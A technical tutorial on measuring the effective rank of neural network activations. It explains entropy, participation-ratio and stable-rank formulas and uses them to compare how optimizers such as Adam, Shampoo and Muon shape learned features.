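# Effective rank of learned representations: how to measure it, compare optimizers with it, and interpret it

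## Representations, covariance spectra and the optimizers being compared

The effective rank of a neural network's representation estimates how many independent directions the network's internal activity uses. A layer with 768 units could vary in 768 directions, but most of the variation usually falls along far fewer. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-style language model with 12 layers of 768 units each. With the common optimizer Adam, the effective rank, computed with an entropy-based formula, averaged about 11 across the layers.

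Researchers compute effective rank from the covariance of the activations. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used it to compare optimizers, the rules that turn the loss gradient into a weight update.

### From activations to a spectrum

A layer with $d$ units turns each input into a vector of $d$ numbers, called activations. This vector is the layer's representation of the input, which many papers call the features or the hidden state. The representations of $N$ inputs form the rows of the $N \times d$ feature matrix $Z$.

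With only two units, every input is a point in the plane and the feature matrix is a cloud of $N$ points. Suppose each unit has variance 5 and the covariance between them is 4. Seen one at a time, the units look equally busy. The cloud, though, is a long ellipse tilted at 45 degrees, because the two activations mostly rise and fall together. The covariance matrix records this:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix},$$

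where $z_i$ is the representation of input $i$ and $\bar z$ is the mean over all inputs. An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction that $C$ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the cloud along that direction. Here the eigenvalues are 9, along the ellipse, and 1, across it. Had the units been uncorrelated, the eigenvalues would have been 5 and 5 and the cloud round. Had they moved in perfect step, the eigenvalues would have been 10 and 0 and the cloud a line. The total variance is 10 each time, and only its division between directions changes. The list of eigenvalues, largest first, is the covariance spectrum.

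The eigenvalues of the covariance can also be computed from singular values. Any matrix $A$ factors as $A = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the singular values, which are non-negative and give the factors by which $A$ stretches space along the columns of $V$. If $s_i$ are the singular values of the feature matrix after subtracting the mean from each column, the eigenvalues of the covariance are $\lambda_i = s_i^2/N$. Some researchers skip the subtraction, in which case the mean activation also contributes to the spectrum. Weight matrices and gradients have singular values too, so the term "effective rank" is also applied to them.

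The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is nearly useless for real activations, because a little noise makes every singular value slightly positive. An effective rank is a smooth count that gives 2 for the round cloud, 1 for the line, and, depending on the formula, some value in between for the ellipse.

### Does the optimizer change the number of directions?

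A large network can reach about the same loss with many weight settings, so two optimizers starting from the same point may stop at different ones. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that choosing an optimizer is therefore a way to choose the kind of solution as well as the speed of reaching it. The question here is whether features trained with one optimizer occupy fewer directions than features trained with another, and whether that difference matters.

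There are good reasons to want either a lower or a higher effective rank. Pascanu and colleagues expect a network that uses less of its capacity on one task to suffer less interference when it learns the next, while Ruan and colleagues think that spreading features over more directions gives the network more to draw on when it learns a new task.

The evidence on how optimizers affect effective rank also conflicts. Pascanu and colleagues found that Shampoo produced features with lower effective rank than SGD or AdamW did, measured by the number of sizeable eigenvalues. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon, whose update rule is closely related to Shampoo's, produced features with higher effective rank than Adam did, measured by the entropy formula.

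### The update rules

Take one weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, which turns an incoming representation of $n$ numbers into $m$ outputs. Let $G_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ at step $t$, a matrix of the same shape, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a small batch of data and steps against it:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, G_t .$$

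Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages, one of the gradient ($M_t$) and one of its elementwise square ($V_t$). After correcting both for having started at zero, it divides one by the square root of the other, entry by entry:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient is consistently small takes steps about as large as one whose gradient is consistently large.

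AdamW adds weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights toward zero:

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the decay strength. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed this form of decay because the older practice, adding a penalty on the weights to the loss, works badly with Adam. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat V_t}$ scales the penalty down too, so weights with large gradients shrink too little. Decoupled decay multiplies all singular values of $W$ by the same factor, so by itself it cannot change any effective rank of the weights, though it does shrink old contributions to $W$ relative to recent ones.

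Adam's division is a simple case of preconditioning. A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient, written out as one long vector, before the step. Adam's is diagonal, so it rescales each weight without regard to the others. A full preconditioner would also account for how weights interact, but for a $768\times768$ weight matrix it would have about 350 billion entries. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, replaced it with two small matrices, one for the rows and one for the columns, which together have about 1.2 million entries:

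$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\tilde G_t,\qquad \tilde G_t = L_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, R_t^{-1/4},$$

where $\tilde G_t$ is the preconditioned gradient and the two small matrices add up products of all the gradients so far:

$$L_t = L_{t-1}+G_tG_t^\top,\qquad R_t = R_{t-1}+G_t^\top G_t .$$

Current versions usually replace the sums with running averages, and many use the exponent $-1/2$ in place of $-1/4$.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, kept no preconditioner at all. Muon averages the gradient into a momentum matrix $M_t$, factors it as $M_t = U_t\Sigma_t V_t^\top$, and throws the singular values away:

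$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U_tV_t^\top .$$

Every nonzero singular value of the update is then one, and such an update is called orthogonalized. Computing the factorization at each step would be slow, so Muon approximates $U_tV_t^\top$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called the Newton–Schulz iteration.

### One step of Shampoo without history is one step of Muon

Now remove Shampoo's memory, so that $L = GG^\top$ and $R = G^\top G$ come from the current gradient alone. With $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, the first of these is $U\Sigma^2U^\top$ and its inverse fourth root is $U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top$. The other side works the same way, and so

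$$(GG^\top)^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^\top G)^{-1/4} = U\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,V^\top = UV^\top .$$

If the gradient has singular values 100, 1 and 0.01, the left factor of Shampoo without accumulation multiplies them by 0.1, 1 and 10, and the right factor does so again, so all three become 1. The result is Muon's direction without momentum. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) gives this derivation and notes a parallel with Adam, which without its running averages reduces to the sign of each gradient entry. Shampoo does the same to the singular values.

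Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Clarifying Shampoo* that the identity requires either a full-rank gradient or a pseudoinverse, which inverts only the nonzero singular values. The exponent matters even more. With $-1/2$ on both sides and no history, the same algebra gives $U\Sigma^{-1}V^\top$, so the singular values 100, 1 and 0.01 become 0.01, 1 and 100, and the weakest direction of the gradient gets the largest step. A running average over many batches should reduce this effect, since each gradient is no longer preconditioned by itself alone.

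History also separates the two optimizers. For Shampoo with any exponent $p$, Eschenhagen and colleagues write the update as Muon's, multiplied on each side by a correction:

$$L^{-p} M R^{-p} = \left[L^{-p}(MM^\top)^{1/4}\right] UV^\top \left[(M^\top M)^{1/4}R^{-p}\right].$$

The corrections would vanish if $L$ and $R$ held only the current momentum and $p$ were $1/4$. In practice, they are not negligible. Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, trained a 162-million-parameter language model and measured the ratio of each update's largest singular value to its average one. The ratio was about 12 for Adam, between 2 and 3 for SOAP, a variant of Shampoo that runs Adam in rotated coordinates, and close to 1 for Muon.

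By this measure, the Shampoo family is much closer to Muon than to Adam, and so are its results. Eschenhagen and colleagues trained a 320-million-parameter language model with each optimizer, tuning each separately. The perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 25.26 for Shampoo with exponent $-1/2$, 25.68 for Muon and 27.74 for AdamW.

It is odd, then, that published studies of features report lower effective rank for Shampoo than for Adam-type optimizers, and higher for Muon. Either the accumulated history changes the features substantially, or the studies differ in something besides the optimizer.

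### Features, weights and updates

Papers on this subject also discuss the rank of at least three different matrices: the feature matrix $Z$, the weight matrix $W$, and the update $\Delta W = W_{t+1}-W_t$ that the optimizer makes in a single step. Some papers measure the raw gradient instead of the update. These matrices are easy to confuse. For example, *Muon<sup>p</sup>* (2026) motivates its measurement by the geometry of the updates, but defines effective rank for a matrix $W$ and plots an average "effective module rank" over training.

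The three are related, but knowing one does not settle another.

The singular values of a layer's weights don't determine the covariance spectrum of its output features. Before any nonlinearity, a layer with weight matrix $W$ turns incoming features with covariance $C$ into outputs with covariance $WCW^\top$, so the output spectrum also depends on $C$ and how $W$ aligns with it. Suppose the incoming variances are 100 and 1 along two axes, and $W$ stretches one axis by 10 and leaves the other unchanged. The singular values of $W$ are 10 and 1 whichever axis it stretches. If it stretches the weak axis, the output variances are 100 and 100. If it stretches the strong axis, they are 10,000 and 1, and the outputs lie almost on a line. A nonlinearity weakens this relationship further and can even add directions of variation. Let a scalar $t$ take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and let a rank-one weight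 matrix send it to the pair $(t,-t)$, so that all four points lie on a line. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, moves them to $(0,2)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, which do not lie on a single line.

**Updates and weights.** The trained weights are the initial weights plus the sum of all updates, and a sum can have a different rank from its terms. Many rank-one steps in different directions can add up to a full-rank matrix, and two full-rank orthogonalized steps can add up to a rank-one matrix, as when $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,-1)$ sum to $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) describes AdamW as building a matrix from many low-rank steps, whereas a single orthogonalized update adds a full-rank matrix. In those experiments, AdamW's output projections were still gaining rank when training ended. Warmup, a gradual increase of the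 learning rate at the start, left AdamW with higher parameter rank and lower loss, so the final rank of the weights depends on the schedule as well as the kind of step. Constraining the weights need not change the rank of the updates much. *Musec* (2026) reports that Muon's updates had nearly full effective rank throughout a language model, and that MuonClip, a variant that limits the weight matrices, hardly lowered it.

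**Features and updates.** Here there is a real constraint, but it runs through the gradient. For a batch of $B$ inputs, the gradient of a layer's weights is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B}\delta_i x_i^\top ,$$

where $x_i$ is the incoming representation of input $i$ and $\delta_i$ is its error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient's rank therefore cannot exceed the number of directions that the incoming representations span. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) derives limits of this kind on gradient-descent updates when a network's inputs and activity are low-dimensional. The gradient can fall well short of that ceiling, however. If two inputs have perpendicular representations but the same error signal $\delta$, the sum collapses to $\delta(x_1+x_2)^\top$, which has rank one. *FISGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting training data, proves a sufficient condition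 for the gradient to reach the full rank of the representations. Roughly, no pattern across the batch that the representations can produce may cancel out in the error signals.

The rank of a gradient can differ widely from that of the activations. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that in two-layer networks a rank-two matrix approximates the gradient of the inner weights well under fairly general assumptions about the data. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) gives a criterion under which updates like Muon's help most when the rank of the gradient is large relative to that of the incoming activations. The rank of the update can also differ from that of the gradient. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to one, however small it was, so a gradient in which a few directions dominate can still produce a nearly full-rank update.

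In practice, weight rank and feature rank often move together. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, trained three networks to classify 3D shapes and measured weights and features separately. Muon gave higher values than Adam for both, by the entropy formula and by the stable rank (which compares the total with the largest direction). In one network, Muon's entropy-based rank for the final layer's features was about twice Adam's. They do not claim that either increase caused the other. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) covers weights, gradients and feature covariances in a single set of image-classification runs. Muon-based variants kept weight rank near the top of its range and had higher feature rank than AdamW-based ones.

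| Matrix | Studies that measured its effective rank |
|---|---|
| Features | Pascanu and colleagues; Ruan and colleagues; Stupariu and Manolache; *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* |
| Weights | *Muon^p*; Stupariu and Manolache; *Spectrally Targeted Muon*; *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* |
| Gradients | *Spectrally Targeted Muon*; *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* |
| Updates | *Musec* |

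Pascanu et al. and Ruan et al. both measured features, so the distinction between features, weights and updates does not explain their disagreement. It does rule out much of the apparent support for either side, because a paper showing that Muon's updates or weights have high rank has not shown anything about its features.

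## Choosing a formula for effective rank

Researchers use the name "effective rank" for several formulas, so two groups that both measure features can still compute different quantities. The tilted ellipse with variances 9 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.38 by the entropy formula, 1.22 by the participation ratio and 1.11 by the stable rank. Applying the entropy formula to the singular values of the data, instead of the eigenvalues of the covariance, gives 1.75.

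All of these formulas use only the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total variance gives the share of the variance along each direction:

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Doubling every activation multiplies all the eigenvalues by four, so each eigenvalue's share of the total variance stays the same. Rotating the activation space also preserves these shares, because it changes the directions of the eigenvectors but not the variance along each one. Effective rank therefore doesn't indicate which units carry the variance.

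As a small example, the features of model A vary in five directions with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The strongest direction has half of the variance, and each of the others has an eighth.

### Threshold rank and top-k energy

The simplest count takes the largest singular values of the feature matrix, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, until they add up to enough. The threshold rank is

$$k_\delta = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i\le k}s_i}{\sum_i s_i}\ge 1-\delta\Big\},$$

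where $\delta$ is the part one is willing to lose. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, who track whether a network is losing capacity, usually set $\delta = 0.01$. Statisticians have long done something similar with variances. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, lists keeping 80% or 90% of the variance among the rules for choosing a number of principal components, and describes such rules as often arbitrary.

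The threshold rank is a whole number from 1 to the ordinary rank, so a large change in the spectrum can leave it the same, and then a tiny further change can move it by one. Model A needs one direction to reach 50% of its variance, four to reach 80% and five to reach 90%.

Top-k energy fixes the number of directions instead and gives the share of the variance they hold:

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_{i\le k}s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

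The top-$k$ energy share lies between $k/r$, where $r$ is the ordinary rank, and 1. A high value means concentrated features, whereas a high value on the other measures means spread-out features. Ruan and colleagues reported it with $k=10$ alongside the entropy rank. In their GPT-2-style model, the top ten directions held on average 86% of the energy under Adam and 83% under Muon, but the entropy rank was 44% higher under Muon (16.0 against 11.1).

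### Entropy rank

The term "effective rank" comes from signal processing. Engineers in that field often tune a parameter until some matrix loses rank, and the ordinary rank, being a whole number, has no slope for a numerical optimizer to follow. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a real-valued replacement, the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

$$R_1 = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big), \qquad 0\ln 0 = 0.$$

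Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is. A draw from $k$ equally likely outcomes has entropy $\ln k$, and the exponential of that is $k$. So $R_1$ is the number of equally weighted directions that would have the same entropy as the spectrum. For model A, the entropy is $\tfrac12\ln 2 + 4\cdot\tfrac18\ln 8 = 2\ln 2$, so the entropy rank is $e^{2\ln 2} = 4$.

Roy and Vetterli proved that the measure lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It equals 1 only when a single direction has all the variance, and it equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero values are the same. In one of their examples, a single parameter $\rho$ controls the correlations among four variables. At $\rho = 0.9$ the ordinary rank is still 4, but the entropy rank is about 1.5.

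They also proved that the entropy rank of a sum of two covariance matrices is at most the sum of their entropy ranks. When a network handles two tasks, the covariance of the pooled features is a weighted sum of the two tasks' covariances plus a rank-one term for the difference between their means, so its entropy rank is at most the sum of the two tasks' entropy ranks plus 1.

Many smooth functions run from 1 to the rank. Roy and Vetterli justify choosing the exponential of an entropy with a result that Campbell published in 1960. If we draw $R$ independent random vectors with the given variances in $M$ directions and multiply together one component from each, there are $M^R$ possible products, most of them with very small variance. We need to keep only about $R_1^R$ of them to reproduce the full set with an error that vanishes as $R$ grows. For model A, that is roughly $4^R$ out of $5^R$.

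The entropy rank is thus an average count of directions per vector over many vectors, so four directions may not be enough for any particular vector. Dropping one of model A's weak directions still loses an eighth of the variance. Del Giudice gives a similar warning about three-dimensional ellipsoids. An ellipsoid with an entropy rank of 2 looks less like a flat disc than one with an entropy rank of 2.5, because its variance falls off along two axes instead of one.

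### The Rényi family

The entropy rank belongs to a family that also contains the ordinary rank, the participation ratio and the stable rank. The family has one parameter, the order $\alpha$:

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

The formula is the exponential of the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$, which generalises Shannon entropy. Ecologists have used it for decades, under the name Hill numbers, to estimate the effective number of species in a habitat. At $\alpha=1$ the formula divides by zero, but its limit as $\alpha \to 1$ is the entropy rank.

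At $\alpha = 2$ it becomes the participation ratio:

$$R_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) credits this formula to Bell and Dean in 1970. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) explains that the formula's reciprocal is a standard tool in condensed matter physics because it distinguishes quantum states that spread over a whole system from states confined to a few sites. Neuroscientists use the participation ratio of the covariance spectrum as the dimension of a neural population's activity.

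As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the largest share matters, and the formula becomes the stable rank:

$$R_\infty = \frac{1}{p_1} = \frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\lambda_1} = \frac{\|Z\|_F^2}{\|Z\|_2^2}.$$

The last form holds for a feature matrix $Z$ with the column means removed, where $\|Z\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries and $\|Z\|_2$ is its largest singular value. The stable rank is also one over the top-1 energy. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) traces the measure to Rudelson and Vershynin in 2007.

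What raising $\alpha$ does is easiest to see through averages. Pick a bit of the total variance at random and note the share of the direction it came from. In model A, half of the picks come from the direction with share 1/2, and the other half from directions with share 1/8. $R_\alpha$ is one over the average of these shares, and $\alpha$ sets the kind of average:

- At $\alpha=0$ it is the harmonic mean, 1/5, which gives 5, the ordinary rank.
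- At $\alpha=1$ it is the geometric mean, 1/4, which gives the entropy rank of 4.
- At $\alpha=2$ it is the ordinary mean, 5/16, which gives a participation ratio of 3.2.
- At $\alpha=\infty$ it is the maximum, 1/2, which gives a stable rank of 2.

A higher order puts more weight on the large shares, so the average rises and the effective rank falls. Therefore, for every spectrum, the entropy rank is at least the participation ratio, which is at least the stable rank. The three are equal when all nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

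Different formulas can give very different values on real data. Del Giudice analyzed 30 personality traits measured in 617,180 people and found an entropy rank of 17.5, a participation ratio of 10.8 and a stable rank of 4.4.

The participation ratio is at most the square of the stable rank, because $\sum_i p_i^2 \ge p_1^2$. The entropy rank has no such bound, so a layer with a single dominant direction can have a large entropy rank if enough weak directions make up the rest of the spectrum.

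**Correlated units.** The participation ratio has an exact link to correlations between units, which Smirnov, Kononov and colleagues (2026), in *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure*, derive. Suppose one rescales all $d$ units to unit variance, and let $\bar r^2$ be the average squared correlation between pairs. Then

$$R_2 = \frac{d}{1+(d-1)\,\bar r^2}.$$

For a layer of 768 units with correlations of about 0.1, this gives a participation ratio of 89. Even these weak correlations reduce the effective dimension by nearly nine tenths, because there are so many pairs of units. Without the rescaling, unequal variances also lower the participation ratio.

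**Noise.** Smirnov and colleagues also prove that independent noise of equal variance in every direction adds the same amount to each expected eigenvalue, which pushes the entropy rank up toward the width of the layer. For example, if 10 of 768 directions carry a signal of variance 1 and noise adds 0.01 to all 768, the stable rank rises from 10 to 17.5, the participation ratio from 10 to 30, and the entropy rank from 10 to 127. The noise has a tenth of the signal's amplitude in each direction, but across all 768 directions it makes up 43% of the total variance. The entropy rank rises most because measures of lower order give more weight to weak directions.

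### Singular values or their squares

Roy and Vetterli defined their measure for any matrix, using that matrix's singular values. In the study of representations there are two natural matrices to put in. The covariance $C$ has the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ as its singular values, and the centred feature matrix has $s_i = \sqrt{N\lambda_i}$. Both choices follow the 2007 definition to the letter, and they give different answers:

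$$p_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2} \quad\text{or}\quad q_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

Taking square roots brings large and small values closer together, so it never lowers the effective rank. Model A's singular values are proportional to 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The first has a share of 1/3 and the others 1/6 each, so the entropy formula gives 4.8, instead of 4.0 without the square roots.

Gowda and Mittal use the unsquared singular values, as does *JetParticle-JEPA* (2026), a paper on particle physics data. Ruan and colleagues, Smirnov and colleagues, and *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) use the squares. All five call the result effective rank. Gowda and Mittal also report the stable rank, which uses squares by definition, so their two measures are computed from different distributions.

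Using squared instead of unsquared singular values can reverse a comparison. For example, one model might have an eigenvalue of 10 and five of 1, while another has four equal eigenvalues. The second model's entropy rank is 4 either way. The first model's is 3.2 when computed from the eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values, and 5.2 when computed from the singular values themselves.

Noise makes the gap much larger. In the example with 10 signal directions out of 768, the entropy rank is 127 on squared values but 655 on unsquared values, which would mean the layer uses 85% of its dimensions.

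The squared version also fits Roy and Vetterli's own interpretation better, because the $\sigma_k$ in their counting argument are variances. For features, those variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance, so researchers should square the singular values if they interpret effective rank as the average number of significant directions.

The unsquared version may still suit some uses because it gives more weight to weak directions than the squared version does. One example is RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues proposed in 2023 for judging self-supervised models without labels. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) computed RankMe from the unsquared singular values of the features and compared it with other ways of picking a layer in seven frozen video and multimodal models. Over 21 combinations of model and task, the chosen layer did worse than the best one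 by an average of 1.43% with RankMe, 2.49% when taking the last layer, and 3.99% with an entropy rank on squared values.

That result can't be attributed to the square root, because they also subtracted each unit's mean and rescaled it to unit variance for the squared version but not for RankMe. Descriptions of RankMe also differ. Smirnov and colleagues describe it as an entropy rank of the covariance, which would mean squaring the singular values.

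Other papers also use these names inconsistently. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) calls the entropy rank "soft rank" and the participation ratio "hard rank". *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) uses "soft-rank" for the participation ratio (the order-2 formula), and *Differential Functionalism* calls the same quantity "effective rank". Readers can interpret a reported value safely only if they find the formula and check its inputs.

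### Two models, opposite rankings

Now compare two larger spectra. Model B has one eigenvalue of 10 and twenty of 1. Model C has ten equal eigenvalues of 1.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank ($\alpha=0$) | 5 | 21 | 10 |
| Threshold rank, 99% of singular values | 5 | 21 | 10 |
| Entropy rank on singular values | 4.8 | 19.8 | 10 |
| Entropy rank ($\alpha=1$) | 4.0 | 13.9 | 10 |
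| Participation ratio ($\alpha=2$) | 3.2 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Stable rank ($\alpha=\infty$) | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Top-1 energy | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| Top-10 energy | 100% | 63% | 100% |

Model B has a higher entropy rank than model C but a lower participation ratio. Both results are correct, because model B has twice as many directions as model C but a third of its variance lies along one of them, while model C uses its directions evenly. The two spectra have the same $R_\alpha$ at an order of about 1.52, with B ranking higher at lower orders and C at higher orders.

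Top-$k$ energy has the same problem, because $k$ determines which model looks more concentrated. Up to $k=4$, model B's leading directions hold a larger share of the variance than model C's, but from $k=5$ to $k=20$, C's hold the larger share. The order of the models by threshold rank also depends on the threshold. To reach 90% of the variance, B needs 18 directions and C needs 9, but to reach 40%, B needs 3 and C needs 4.

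If one model's curve of top-k energy against $k$ lies on or below another's at every $k$, its $R_\alpha$ is at least as high at every order $\alpha$, because each member of the family rises when variance moves from larger to smaller eigenvalues. The choice of order then cannot reverse their ranking. If the curves cross, as those of B and C do, the ranking may depend on the order. Jha and Reagen check for this dependence more directly by computing $R_\alpha$ at six orders from 0.5 to 5.

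The choice of formula is relevant to the conflict between the Shampoo and Muon results. A count of sizeable eigenvalues, like that of Pascanu and colleagues, requires a cutoff and may not rank two models in the same order as entropy rank. Entropy rank and top-10 energy agree in Ruan and colleagues' runs, which makes it less likely that their result for Muon depends on the formula. But this agreement is little evidence of what a count of sizeable eigenvalues would have shown on the same features.

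### The exponent of a power-law spectrum

The measures so far reduce a spectrum to a number of directions. One can also describe how fast the eigenvalues fall. Where they follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\gamma},$$

the logarithm of $\lambda_i$ is a straight line in the logarithm of $i$, and the decay exponent $\gamma$ is the steepness of that line. An exponent of 0 means a flat spectrum, and larger values mean a faster fall. In practice one fits the line to a chosen range of eigenvalues. Many papers write this exponent as $\alpha$, which invites confusion with the Rényi order. The exponent for singular values is half the exponent for eigenvalues, so the question of squares returns here as a factor of two.

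A single exponent can go with very different effective ranks. These are the values for exact power laws:

| Exponent and width | Entropy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1$, 768 units | 152 | 32 | 7.2 |
| $\gamma=1$, 1,536 units | 235 | 38 | 7.9 |
| $\gamma=2$, 768 units | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

With $\gamma=1$, doubling the width raises the entropy rank by 55% but the participation ratio by only 20%, although the spectrum keeps the same shape. The added directions are all weak, and the entropy rank weights them more heavily than the participation ratio does. Jha and Reagen found a similar gap between the growth of their soft and hard ranks in language models trained with AdamW. As the width grows, all three measures level off if $\gamma>1$ and keep growing if $\gamma\le 1$.

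The exponent therefore suits comparisons between layers of different widths, where a raw count would partly reflect the number of units. But its fitted value depends on which eigenvalues the fit includes, because the largest few often deviate from the power law, while noise and small samples distort the smallest. Some spectra also don't follow a power law. Model B has one large eigenvalue followed by a flat row of smaller ones, so an exponent fitted to its spectrum would describe neither part.

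### Matching the measure to the question

The stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, is the most direct way to check whether a single direction dominates. Del Giudice advises against it for general use because it cannot distinguish spectra with the same largest eigenvalue and the same sum. For example, four variables with eigenvalues (2, 2, 0, 0) and four with (2, 1, 1, 0) both have a stable rank of 2. This limitation is acceptable for detecting dominance, which is what the ratio measures.

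The entropy rank is a reasonable default for measuring how widely the variance spreads, and Del Giudice recommends it for general purposes. It is the natural choice when weak directions may matter, for instance when a later task might use features that the current one barely uses. But it is the most sensitive to noise of the three named members of the family.

The participation ratio is better when overcounting directions would be worse than undercounting them. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates how many independent abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures, and it uses the participation ratio because an inflated count would make the set look broader than it is. A claim that one optimizer gives richer features than another runs a similar risk, so it is stronger if it also holds for the participation ratio.

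Threshold rank and top-k energy suit practical questions about compression. An engineer who wants to keep 99% of the variance needs the threshold rank computed on variances, and one who has room for ten directions needs the top-10 energy. They are weaker as general measures of richness because their values depend on a cutoff that the data do not determine.

Stable rank alone can hide important differences that entropy rank reveals. Gowda and Mittal trained 4,084 small networks to imitate linear functions from 32 examples and measured the features throughout training. In 2,151 runs, the stable rank fell to 1.5 or below and did not properly recover, so a reader with only that number might call them all collapsed. In 1,045 of these runs, the entropy rank (computed from unsquared singular values) was still above 1.5 at the end, and 41% of them reached a loss below 0.001. In the other 1,106, the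 stable rank was within 0.05 of its minimum and the entropy rank had also fallen to 1.5 or less, and only 0.9% reached that loss. Gowda and Mittal chose the thresholds themselves, and the link between entropy rank and success is a correlation.

A paper that compares optimizers should report at least two measures of different order, such as the entropy rank and the participation ratio, and specify whether it squared the singular values. It should also publish the whole spectrum, at least as a plot on logarithmic axes and preferably as a list of eigenvalues. Other groups can then apply a different formula to the same features without retraining the models.

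## Computing effective rank on a trained network

Effective rank is a property of a layer's activations on particular inputs, so computing it requires several decisions before applying a formula. The same formula on the same layer can give 1 or 300, depending on how you prepare the activations.

### The layer and the probe point

A transformer processes text through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens (the words and word pieces that the model reads), and a feed-forward network, which handles each token separately. The feed-forward network maps the token's vector to a hidden layer, often four times as wide, applies a nonlinearity and projects the result back to the original width.

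Ruan and colleagues record the output vector of each block, which has 768 units in their GPT-2-style model. Jha and Reagen record the hidden layer of the feed-forward network, which has 3,072 units in their base model. Both choices are reasonable, but the ranks aren't comparable because the two layers differ in width and in position relative to the nonlinearity.

Even within the feed-forward network, effective rank depends on whether activations are recorded before or after the nonlinearity. In their earlier paper *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) measured both while training GPT-2-style models and found that spectral entropy and participation ratio were higher after the nonlinearity throughout training. Activations recorded before it show what the layer's weights do to the incoming features, while those recorded after it show what the next weight matrix receives. In networks that multiply two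 projections together at this point, with one acting as a gate, Jha and Reagen use the gate's projection as the "before" measurement, though another group could reasonably choose differently.

A classifier's head, the final matrix that turns features into one score per class, changes the rank again. With ten classes, the scores can vary in at most ten directions, whatever the rank of the features. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) measures a threshold rank both before and after the head.

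Reports should also give the rank of each layer, since an average can hide layers where the optimizers' order reverses. In the vision transformer that Ruan and colleagues trained, SGD had a higher entropy rank than Muon in layers 7 to 10, although its average over all layers was about half of Muon's.

### The inputs

Every model in a comparison should see the same inputs. Whether these come from the training data or from held-out data depends on the question. Late in training, a classifier's features for training images of the same class can cluster tightly around their mean, an effect Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 as neural collapse. With ten classes, the centred class means span at most nine directions, so the rank on training images can fall toward 9 while the features of new images remain more spread out. Held-out inputs are therefore better for questions about generalisation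 or transfer. Ruan and colleagues use them, as do Jha and Reagen.

Effective rank also depends on what each row of the feature matrix represents. For language models, Ruan and colleagues use one row per validation token. For the vision transformer, they average the representations of all validation images in a class and use one row per class. Averaging removes most of the variation between images of the same class, so their language and vision ranks measure different kinds of spread.

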